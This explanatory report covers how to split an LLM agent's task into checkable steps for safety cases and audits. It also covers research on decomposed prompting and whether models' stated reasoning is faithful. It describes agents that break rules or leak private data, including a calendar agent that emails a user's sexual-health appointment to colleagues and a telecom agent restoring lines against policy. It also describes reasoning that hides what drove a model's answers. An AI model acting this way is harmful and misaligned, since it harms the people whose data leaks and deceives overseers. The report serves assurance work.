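# Decomposing an LLM Agent's Task into Checkable Steps for Safety Assurance and Auditing

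## Agents, steps, safety cases and audits

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps by calling tools such as email, databases or code. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. An agent can do harm before anyone has read its output, so engineers want ways to inspect its work piece by piece. One way is decomposition, in which they divide the task into parts, test each part, and adopt a rule for recombining them. Short pieces of work are easier to check than long ones, and a stored record of them lets an outsider examine the work later. It is much less clear whether good results on the parts justify trust in the whole.

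### The agent and its loop

Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a language model can only write text, and that a tool call is a piece of that text containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The model cannot send an email itself, for example. The software around the model reads the call, runs it with its own passwords and connections, and can add the result to the model's next prompt. The model then writes more text based on that prompt.

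In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. They call the software that runs the loop the harness. They caution that "plan" means only that the model's output would count as planning if a person had written it, and implies nothing about understanding.

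Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it may take steps that nobody wrote in advance. It stops to ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy and, with permission, works the policy into its plan and continues.

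Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code that a programmer wrote beforehand controls the path, from agents, in which the model controls the path as it goes. The simplest workflow is a chain in which each call to the model processes the output of the previous call, and the programmer can put a test between any two calls. For example, a program might have the model outline a document, then test the outline against some criteria before having the model write the document.

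Weber applies the word "agent" to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, even one without tools, while Reid and colleagues reserve it for systems with the loop. The narrower sense is more useful here because the loop changes what an inspector can prepare for. A workflow's programmer knows the steps before the first run and can write a test for each. An agent's steps are determined during the run and may differ the next time, so an inspector has to rely on boundaries that every run will have. Tool calls are the obvious choice because the harness must handle each one anyway, and can store it, hold it for approval or refuse it.

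Even when steps run in a fixed order, people may not check the results. Weber notes that commercial workflow platforms typically run unattended and that people see intermediate results only at checkpoints a designer has built in.

### A calendar agent in five steps

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to break down completely, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. After each edit, the agent looks for conflicts, settles them and notifies the people affected. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. Fixed rules would work poorly because a clash often has no single solution (a meeting can be delayed, cancelled or moved) and settling it may take negotiation by email.

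Suppose that a private appointment clashes with a work meeting at noon. One natural way to divide the task is this:

| Step | Input | Output | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar | The user's latest edit | All events with their details, from `list_events` | The list is complete and current |
| 2. Find the conflict | The list of events | The two events that clash | The two times really overlap |
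| 3. Choose a new time | The clash and the free slots | A proposal: 3 p.m. | The slot is free and the user agrees |
| 4. Update the event | The meeting and the new time | The changed entry, through `update_event` | Only this meeting moved, and it moved to 3 p.m. |
| 5. Write and send the notice | The changed entry, the attendees and everything the model has read so far | A message, through `send_email` | The right people receive the right time |

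Each row is a step, which is a part of the agent's task with a stated input, a stated output and a place where someone can inspect it. The step record stores the step's input, output, tool calls and stated reasons. A check is any test that a step can pass or fail, whether it is done by a fixed rule, a formal proof, another model or a person. For example, a two-line rule can check whether two times overlap, but only the user can say whether 3 p.m. is convenient.

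Steps 1, 4 and 5 each contain a tool call, so they are visible in the harness without extra work. Steps 2 and 3 happen in the model's own text, so they can be inspected only if the builder makes the model write out the conflict and the proposed time as separate outputs.

Aalto University's course text *Multi-Step Workflows and Bounded Autonomy* also distinguishes deterministic steps, such as looking up a record, from steps that depend on a model, such as drafting a reply. It suggests splitting a workflow into a phase that only reads and a phase that can write, with tighter control over the second. The calendar agent moves from reading to writing between steps 3 and 4. The user approves the new time at that point, which looks like the sensible place to ask. Users of Anthropic's products can do something similar by always allowing the agent to read the calendar but requiring approval before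 it sends an invitation.

### The leak

In Doshi and colleagues' version, the private appointment is for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from 12 to 1 the next day. It clashes with a one-hour work meeting with a colleague named Bob. The agent proposes moving the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then moves it and emails the colleagues concerned, disclosing the appointment.

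No attacker took part, and every tool worked. The agent read the calendar correctly, found a real clash, proposed a free slot, got the user's consent and moved the right meeting. The email also did much of what a good notice should do, since it reached the attendees and told them about the change. A reviewer who compared it with the attendee list and the new entry would pass it. But the user had approved only the new time and had not seen the email's wording, because the email did not exist yet.

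The disclosure can be seen partly as a failure of step 5, since it appears in that step's output and a check for private details might have stopped it. But someone must first think of that check. Doshi and colleagues consider using a second model to screen outgoing mail, and find that this requires the builder to anticipate the problem. The screening model can also fail to infer from an appointment's title that the matter is sensitive, or it can block a harmless message.

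Better screening of the email's text alone would still leave a problem, because the same words are appropriate in the calendar, where the user put them. The relevant standard is contextual integrity, a privacy theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, medical data that a patient properly gives a physician would be out of place with a bank's loan officer. To judge the notice, a checker therefore needs to establish both where the detail came from (step 1) and who is about to receive it (step 5), which it cannot do from the calendar reading or the email alone. Doshi and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's risks stem less from individual tool calls than from how tools, data and contexts combine, so they apply a hazard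 analysis from safety engineering to the calendar agent.

Large-scale data on agents also misses how steps combine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls, on a scale from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, which is fair for a typical reminder but a poor guide to the risk of one that includes a diagnosis from an earlier call. The researchers acknowledge that they had to analyse actions in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combine into longer sequences. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the total, and the researchers count an email to a customer among them. The calendar agent's notice is also irreversible, so a check that runs after `send_email` may help an investigator but comes too late for the user.

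*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on 936 tasks in working copies of email, calendar, chat and other applications filled with invented data. In a single run, the best agent leaked at least one protected detail to a forbidden recipient in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst did so in 94.4%. All 12 agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the tasks. Among the sources of leaked information, the calendar had the highest average leak rate.

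These numbers come from a stress test, so they don't estimate everyday risk. Guo and colleagues phrased the instructions to invite over-sharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and they kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. The agents also guarded medical information better than everyday details such as travel bookings, so current agents disclose the kind of appointment in the running example less readily. The study still shows that capable agents can leak information while completing a task properly.

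In the experiment, Claude Opus 5 had a leakage rate of 32.5% in one harness and 43.6% in another, so testing the model alone would not have shown how the agent behaves. The judge, itself a language model, identified the step at which each leak happened, but it had the record of the whole run and a list of protected details and forbidden recipients. The agents did not have that list, and an ordinary check on the calendar agent's fifth step would not have it either unless the builder had drawn it up.

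### Who relies on the checks

Before anyone connects the calendar agent to real calendars, somebody must decide that it is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aircraft and car makers, later adopted them. The developer usually writes the safety case for the people who must accept or refuse the risk. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest using safety cases in both company self-regulation and government regulation.

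Under this definition, a safety case covers an agent only in the stated setting. For example, a case for an agent that writes only to colleagues within one firm no longer covers that agent once someone gives it clients' addresses.

Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI developers have adopted safety cases. In established safety engineering, they argue, engineers develop the case alongside the system, from the start of development to retirement, and draw on the design decisions that removed or reduced each danger. AI developers tend to build theirs from test results collected around the time of release. Engineers do not consider an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. They also warn of "paper safety", their field's term for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise and confirms what everyone had already decided. A file of five passed checks on the calendar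 agent could easily become such an exercise.

An audit is an examination, by someone other than the builder, of whether a system did, and does, what the builder claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies that develop the most capable models, names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need to know this. Developers face commercial pressure to release, which makes them poor judges of their own precautions. Outsiders are free of that pressure but often lack access, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to material that companies do not publish. For example, METR, an evaluation group, assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft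 of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

For the calendar agent, the comparable material is the step records. Although all five checks passed, an auditor could still find the leaked appointment in these records months later if the builder had stored the full text of the email and enough of the first step to trace the appointment to its source. Writing the safety case is harder because its argument has to hold for emails the agent has not yet written.

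Both can go wrong through what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, where an assessor examines a component in isolation and treats the result as enough to judge the whole system. Taking the calendar agent's five passes as proof that the task went safely would be a clear example. Checks on steps can still be useful, because a different set of steps, or a check that followed the appointment from the calendar to the email, might well have stopped the leak. An argument from checks on the parts to the safety of the whole needs five premises, which concern the record, its coverage, the checks, their independence and the way safe steps combine.

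## The safety argument and its five premises

The builder of the calendar agent has step records and five passed checks, and would like to conclude that the agent is safe enough to use. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Record: the step records show what the agent did and what later steps relied on.
2. Coverage: the builder has traced every listed harm to the steps that could contribute to it.
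3. Checks: each check catches a bad step at a known rate.
4. Independence: faults do not spread unseen between steps, and a step and its check do not share causes of failure beyond a measured amount.
5. Composition: given the first four premises, steps that each pass make an acceptably safe task.

Therefore, the task is acceptably safe in the stated setting.

Composition includes the condition "given the first four premises." Without it, Composition would mean that a task is safe whenever all its steps pass. The leak refutes that, because all five steps passed and the email still disclosed the appointment. The other premises would also be unnecessary. With the condition, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The argument also assumes that the harness stops the run when a step fails.

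"Acceptably" allows some failures, and the people who accept the risk have to decide how many. That is why the Checks and Independence premises involve rates and amounts.

### How each premise can fail alone

Suppose that after the leak, the builder adds disclosure of private details to the list of harms and has a second model (the screener) read every notice before it goes out. The agent can still do harm if any one of the five premises is false.

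Record fails when the calendar returns a title and a description for each event but the harness stores only the titles. The appointment has the title "Busy" and the clinic's name in its description, and the agent copies the clinic's name into the notice. The screener compares the notice with the stored entries, finds no match and passes it. A better screener would not help. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves that when an acceptable run and an unacceptable run look identical to a checker, the checker cannot judge both correctly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an agent's actions, warns that safeguards which inspect only the final answer or the current tool call can miss private information flowing into a public output.

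Coverage fails if the builder lists disclosure as a harm but considers only one cause, that step 5 writes to the wrong address. The builder then sees no need for a screener, and the check on step 5 compares the recipients with the attendee list. That check catches every wrong address, but Bob's address is correct, so he receives the diagnosis.

Coverage is also limited because it concerns only listed harms. If nobody had thought to list disclosure, the premise would be true as worded and the agent would still leak. The builder therefore has to defend the list as well as the tracing. Huang applied four fault-finding methods to 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer-service agent, and together they flagged 407. Huang does not count the other 49 as evidence of good behaviour, because they could contain faults that none of the methods looks for.

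Now suppose the Checks premise is false. The builder tested the screener on emails that name an illness, and it caught 99% of them. Real notices more often name a clinic, and the screener catches 60% of those. If the agent puts a private detail into one notice in 200, the builder expects one leak in 20,000 notices but gets one in 500. For a firm that sends 1,000 notices a week, that means two leaks a week instead of one every 20 weeks.

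Independence can fail even when the 99% figure is accurate for a fair sample of leaky emails that people wrote for the test. Suppose the same model writes and screens the notices. If it mistakes the title "Riverside follow-up" for a work matter, it includes the title in the notice and then passes the notice for the same reason. If all of the agent's own lapses are like this, the screener catches none of them, and one notice in 200 leaks. An error in one step can also affect later steps. If step 1 reads the calendar in the wrong time zone, the later steps and their checks all use the same wrong hours, so their results are consistent with one another.

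A failure of Composition is harder to spot because no single step has gone wrong. Suppose a rule lets a notice give either the user's whereabouts or a general reason for the change, but never both. Bob's notice mentions Mill Street, and the notice to another attendee, Carol, mentions a medical appointment. The screener correctly finds that neither notice discloses the diagnosis. But Bob and Carol share an office, and the only medical building on Mill Street is a sexual health clinic. Only a test of both notices together would have caught the disclosure.

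### How a safety case splits a claim

Safety engineers have long argued from parts to a whole, although the parts are usually claims rather than task steps. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. Supporting claims may need support of their own, and the chain ends in evidence.

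Engineers commonly draw such arguments in one of two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that may be true or false, evidence is a pointer to an observation or experiment, and an argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses goals for claims, strategies for arguments and solutions for evidence. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that GSN also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 indicating that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

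The argument is the easiest element to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published safety case for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The calendar agent's case would have the same gap if the builder put "the screener caught 99% of test emails" under "notices disclose nothing private" without arguing that the test emails resemble real ones.

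In some early safety cases, a line from a claim to its sub-claims showed only how the case was divided into sections. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, say that every step of reasoning in a finished case should be deductive, so that the sub-claims together entail the parent claim. In current practice many steps are inductive, which means that the sub-claims make the parent claim likely but leave room for doubts that can go unnoticed.

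Their example is a claim that a test process is sound. It has three sub-claims: the means of judging the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that people will use. These entail the parent claim only if nothing else can undermine a test, so Bloomfield and Rushby add that condition as a side-claim, which needs its own evidence. If the engineers cannot yet supply a side-claim, a drawing tool could insert one labeled "something missing here" to keep the gap visible.

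Splitting a claim over a list, such as components or dangers, requires support for two things: that the list is complete, and that the parent claim distributes over its items, meaning that if it is true of each item, it is true of the whole. Some claims about the calendar agent distribute over its steps. For example, if no step calls a tool outside the permitted three, then the run doesn't either. "Discloses nothing private" does not distribute, since Bob's notice and Carol's notice each disclose nothing private on their own but disclose something private together. In the five-premise argument, Composition serves as the side-claim about distribution. A builder who lists five passed steps under "the task is safe" without defending Composition has an inductive inference at the top of the case.

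Bloomfield and Rushby are just as demanding about evidence, which has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how probable the evidence *e* is if the claim *c* is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Suppose the claim is that a notice discloses nothing private, and the evidence is that the agent passed its original five checks. None of those checks looks for private details, so a leaking run passes about as often as a clean one, say 95% of the time. The measure is then (0.95 − 0.95) / 1.90, or zero. A screener that passes 95% of clean notices and 5% of leaking ones scores (0.95 − 0.05) / 1.00, or 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer "low", "medium" and "high", but even a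 rough estimate would have shown that passing the five checks doesn't support this claim.

They also ask engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, for example because the builder tested the screener on last year's model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as one leaked email. A separate team can also build a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

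### Splitting a claim and splitting a task

The five steps divide the calendar agent's work chronologically. A safety case divides a claim about that work, and the claim's natural parts may be quite different from the steps. The first two claims below follow requirements that Doshi and colleagues derive for their agent: notices must leave out private information that the user has not authorised the agent to share, and every other attendee must hear promptly about any change.

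| Sub-claim | Steps that bear on it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No private detail reaches someone who should not have it | 1 and 5 | The origin of each detail in the notices, and everyone who receives them |
| Every other attendee hears promptly of a change | 4 and 5 | A message to each attendee after each update |
| The agent moves only the meeting that the user agreed to move | 3 and 4 | A match between the user's approval and the changed entry |
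| The agent in use is the one the builder tested | None | A match of model, instructions, tools and permissions |

Step 5 is relevant to two sub-claims, and a notice can satisfy one while violating the other. Step 2, which finds the clash, isn't tied to any sub-claim because missing a clash would inconvenience the user but cause none of these harms. The last sub-claim doesn't correspond to any step, and an inspector couldn't tell from the step records of the test runs whether the builder has changed the model since then.

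A builder could make the two splits match by writing one safety claim for each step, but then neither the claim about reading the calendar nor the claim about sending mail would cover the private detail. It is safer to choose the claims first and then ask which steps, or combinations of steps, can supply evidence for each. A team might then redraw the steps, for instance by giving the part of the agent that writes the notice only the new time and the attendees' names.

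### Putting the results together

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a parent claim by multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim, provided the sub-claims are independent and entail the parent. With 95% confidence in each of the five premises, confidence in the conclusion is about 77%. When they cannot multiply, they add the doubts, so five doubts of 5% leave 75% confidence in the conclusion.

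Such figures deserve caution. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby believe their simpler rule avoids this problem, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that Bloomfield and Rushby later attached little significance to the absolute values and recommended them only for comparison. On that reading, the builder cannot use the 77% to decide whether to release the calendar agent, though the calculation may help find the weakest premise.

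Huang asks the more basic question of whether the results can be combined at all. In 32 of the telecom runs, the agent had seen a record that a customer's contract had ended, and in 30 of those it restored the phone line anyway, against the rules. The benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes. A gate, which is software that refuses forbidden tool calls, would have blocked all 30. But its guarantee covers only an agent with the gate, so it can't be combined with test results for the agent without one. Huang therefore keeps a ledger that marks each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Two sources of evidence that share the same labels count as one.

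The ledger also shows that a test without violations may prove little. In 456 runs, the telecom agent never broke the rule against making two tool calls in one message. The runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so Huang treats the tasks as the independent units and gets an upper bound of 2.6% on the rate of violations, with 95% confidence. Huang proves that such bounds add up without any assumption of independence, but their 5% chances of error add up too. Five rules with equally clean results would therefore support a bound of 13% on the rate of breaking at least one of them, with only 75% confidence.

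The Composable Assurance Framework is an attempt to automate this bookkeeping. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, attaches a machine-readable assertion to each component of an AI system, such as a dataset or a model. It names a property and describes it, gives a measured value and the metric behind it, links to the evidence, and lists the conditions under which the value holds. The framework then has three rules:

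- Propagation carries an assertion through a change. When the builders of a chatbot merge 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, the rule takes the weighted average, 92%.
- Aggregation combines parallel components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
- Dependency makes one assertion conditional on others. The chatbot counts as truthful only if checks have verified both the accuracy of its data and the quality of its searches.

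Whether the arithmetic is right depends on the question. If users ask mostly about the new documents, the relevant accuracy is closer to 80% than to 92%. Taking the minimum would be a poor rule for an agent's steps because it gives only the best case. Suppose one step is safe in 80% of runs, another in 60%, and the task is safe only when both are. The task is then safe in at most 60% of runs, which happens when every failure of the first step coincides with a failure of the second. If the steps fail independently, the figure is 48%, and if they never fail together, it is 40%.

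Zhao allows a property to change its type along the way. For example, a yes-or-no test may show that a dataset is free of personal information, while a model trained on it gets a score for how well it resists attempts to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Someone could perhaps write a similar rule that turns "private" in the calendar into "not for Bob" in the email. But they would already have to know how the steps combine, so the framework can apply a composition rule but cannot justify one. Its only case study is a worked example of a single chatbot. Zhao acknowledges that the framework works best with certain, easily quantified evidence, and suggests signed expert reviews for the rest.

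### Starting from the whole system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, works in the opposite direction. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper takes the whole system as the subject of the safety case, whether the AI in it is narrow or general-purpose, and keeps established norms of safety assurance, including sensitivity to context, traceability and effort in proportion to risk. For the calendar agent, the whole system would plausibly include the people who receive its mail. Including them makes the Mill Street leak easier to foresee, because the leak depends on what two colleagues in one office can work out together.

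Habli also co-wrote, with Feakins and Morgan, the 2026 criticism that AI safety cases neglect established practice. They criticise what they call alignment safety cases, which researchers and developers concerned with catastrophic risks from frontier AI have proposed since 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, was an early template. It offers 16 arguments as building blocks and rates each for practicality, strength and how well it would extend to very powerful systems, and no argument gets full marks on all three.

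Feakins and colleagues object not only to collecting evidence late but also to splitting the safety case, as in one proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case". They argue that decisions in one phase of development affect the risks in the next, so separate cases lose the benefits of a safety case. They also argue that alignment researchers can't justify safety cases by their record in dangerous industries if they abandon the methods that produced that record, especially hazard analysis.

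Feakins and colleagues still accept that safety cases contain analyses of components as well as of the whole system. Their sample case splits its top claim between two dangers, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, that split would need a side-claim that no other danger matters, though the two dangers are only illustrations. The criticism does count against a five-premise argument that begins with the step records. The builder has to list the harms before choosing the steps and checks, and keep the list up to date afterwards.

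Alignment researchers do not seem to have replied directly. Clymer and colleagues had already said that they were focusing on the decision to deploy, and that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues see separating deployment from training as part of the problem.

The speed at which AI systems change provides a partial defence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage, all of which autonomous AI systems strain. Zhao considers certification that takes years unworkable for teams that release new models every week. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the assurance field, had already seen conventional cases struggle with autonomous systems built on machine learning. These are good reasons to automate the upkeep of a safety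 case, but the builder still has to do hazard analysis. If the calendar agent gets a new model every month, the builder has to check every month whether the old list of harms and the catch rates measured on the old model's mistakes still apply.

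## Decomposed prompting and what its records show

The Record premise claims that the step records show what the agent did and what later steps relied on. The second claim is harder to support. The model has read the whole calendar and its own earlier output before the calendar agent writes its notice, and nothing in the notice marks which of that text influenced it. Decomposed prompting might help with both claims. In this family of methods, a model splits a task into sub-tasks, and each sub-task goes to its own prompt, model or program, which produces a record of questions and answers. Researchers first developed these methods to get more correct answers from weaker models, and only later tested whether the record accurately describes how a model reached its answer.

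### A program made of prompts

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, describe a system with three kinds of parts. The decomposer, a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, splits the task. Handlers carry out the sub-tasks. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes text between them. Together they produce a program of triples:

(*f*₁, *Q*₁, *A*₁), (*f*₂, *Q*₂, *A*₂), …, (*f*ₖ, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ)

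Here *f* is a sub-task function, *Q* is the sub-question the controller sends it, and *A* is the answer it returns. The last answer, *A*ₖ, is the answer to the whole task.

One of their examples asks for the first letter of every word in "Jack Ryan", separated by spaces. The finished program looks like this:

| Sub-task function | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | What are the words in "Jack Ryan"? | "Jack", "Ryan" |
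| `str_pos`, once for each word | What is the first letter of the word? | "J", "R" |
| `merge` | Join "J" and "R" with spaces | "J R" |

The decomposer writes this program one line at a time. It starts with the sub-question about the words and names `split` as the function. The controller sends the question to `split`, adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt and asks for the next sub-question. Since the second line applies to every word, the controller sends `str_pos` one question about "Jack" and another about "Ryan", then collects the two letters. After the third answer, the decomposer writes a marker that ends the program, and the controller returns "J R".

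In this example, `split` and `merge` are prompts, each with a few examples of its own task. `str_pos` is decomposed further because the GPT-3 model in the experiment was bad at finding a letter by its position. It calls `split` to list the letters with their numbers, then calls another handler to pick the right entry. A handler can also be an ordinary program, such as a calculator or a search engine.

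Khot and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-3 models and compared their system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which one model writes out its reasoning in a single text before answering. On lists of names longer than any in the examples, decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% correct, while the accuracy of chain of thought dropped, even when its prompt included the same procedure. Just using a separate handler to extract the final number raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on one set of arithmetic word problems and from 36% to 50.6% on another. Today's best models can solve problems of this kind without such help.

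Decomposed prompting was meant to improve accuracy and make debugging easier. Khot and colleagues compare the handlers to functions in a software library, which a programmer can test and replace one at a time. The design also helps inspectors, though this benefit was largely incidental. In one failed run, the task was to join the third letters of five names, the first of which was "Nancy", and the system returned "c" as the first letter instead of "n". The triples show that `split` had numbered the letters of "Nancy" correctly and that the next handler had picked the fourth letter instead of the third. Anyone can rerun that one call, or replace the handler with a line of code.

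A chain of thought can display a similar slip. In one of the paper's examples, the model numbers the letters of "Sheila" correctly and then gives the third as "i". In decomposed prompting, the handler that joins the letters receives only the letters, so a wrong "c" in its input must have come from the recorded step. But a model writing a chain of thought can still see the original names, so it could ignore its own slip or correct it without saying so.

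The triples still don't show why a handler picked the wrong letter. They also may not reveal a bad plan. Khot and colleagues tried a version in which the decomposer wrote a separate sub-question for each word, and noted that it could skip a word, repeat one or change the order. Every triple could still be correct, so an inspector would have to compare the sub-questions with the original task to notice that one is missing.

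### Least-to-most prompting and present agents

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a simpler scheme with two stages. A model first breaks the problem into a list of easier ones. It then solves these in order, ending with the original problem, and each prompt includes all earlier questions and answers. For example, to join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", it first solves "think, machine" and gets "ke", then adds the "g" from "learning".

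With a GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on 12-word lists from 31.8% with chain of thought to 74.0%. On a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought. Seven of the 13 failures on that test came from reading "after" as "and". In one of these, the model translated both halves of the command correctly but joined them in the wrong order, so checking each half separately would have missed the error.

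Least-to-most prompting leaves a weaker record than decomposed prompting. Its final call contains the whole problem as well as the partial answers, so the model could ignore those answers and solve the problem from scratch. An inspector can see which partial answers the model had, but not whether it used them.

Current agents plan their own steps, whereas in the 2022 decomposed prompting system, people wrote the examples that showed the decomposer how to split a task and which handlers existed. Current agents resemble least-to-most prompting in that they usually keep every earlier tool result in one growing context, so the calendar agent's fifth step receives the appointment. If that step received only the new time and the attendees' names, the triple would contain everything the handler had been given, and an inspector could confirm that the clinic's name was not there.

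### The 2023 faithfulness experiment

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its output. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether splitting a question into parts makes the stated reasoning more faithful. The experiments used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that take several steps to answer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

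The model reasoned in three ways. With chain of thought, it wrote free-form steps. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them, all in one context. With factored decomposition, it also wrote sub-questions, but answered each in a fresh context that did not contain the original question. It could then revise the remaining sub-questions based on the answers. When it had enough answers, a final call received the original question with the list of sub-questions and answers. One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked separately when each band had formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

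| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under biasing context, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, or about 50 more wrong answers in 1,200. It was still more accurate than giving the model worked examples without letting it reason, which scored 79.7%.

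The two sensitivity measures test whether the model used its stated reasoning. For the first, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and plotted how often the model already gave its eventual answer. The score is roughly the area between that curve and 100%, so a high score means that the model needed more of the reasoning. For the second, they had the same model, in a separate context, insert a mistake into one step, and the reasoning then continued from the mistake to a new answer. With chain of thought, the answer changed only 9.6% of the time, which suggests that much of the stated reasoning did not affect the answer as it appeared to.

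The model changed a third of its answers when its steps were corrupted, which is an improvement but still not a high rate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained mistakes that should almost certainly have led to a different answer. If that share holds for factored decomposition, the model kept its answer in about half of the cases where it should have changed it. A model that relies more on its recorded steps is also more likely to pass on their errors, so a wrong time zone in step 1 is more likely to reach the email.

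*Why2Speak* (2026) found that counting changed answers greatly overstates how much a model depends on its reasoning, because disturbing the format is enough to change behaviour. Replacing part of the reasoning with neutral filler gives a fairer comparison, but the 2023 experiment did not include this control. Its planted mistakes left the format intact, so the problem probably affects those scores less than the scores for shortened reasoning.

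The last row of the table measures the effect of two influences that the researchers never saw mentioned in the model's reasoning. The figures of −11.3 and −3.6 are averages over two very different tests. In one, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A, which might bias the model toward choosing A again. Scores changed little in this test. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points, chain-of-thought decomposition lost 2.8, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, which the researchers attributed to noise. In the other test, the user said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. Chain of thought then lost 21.3 points, chain-of-thought decomposition lost 29.1, and factored decomposition lost 9.2. The advantage of factored decomposition therefore comes almost entirely from being less affected by a user's suggestion.

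Separate contexts help here because the user's remark cannot affect the answer to a call that doesn't include it. If the user says The Shins are the younger band, the call that looks up when The Shins formed does not include that remark. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model works through the same sub-questions with the remark in its context, and this method did worse than ordinary chain of thought. Writing the reasoning as sub-questions was evidently not enough to counter this influence.

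The model sees the original question again when it combines the sub-answers, so this step is not protected from the user's suggestion. The model can discount sub-answers that conflict with the suggestion, and it may already have chosen slanted sub-questions. Even without any bias, Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw sub-questions that made no sense outside their original context, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Occasionally the sub-answers supported more than one option and the model picked one without explanation, so the record contained every sub-answer but not the reason for the most important decision.

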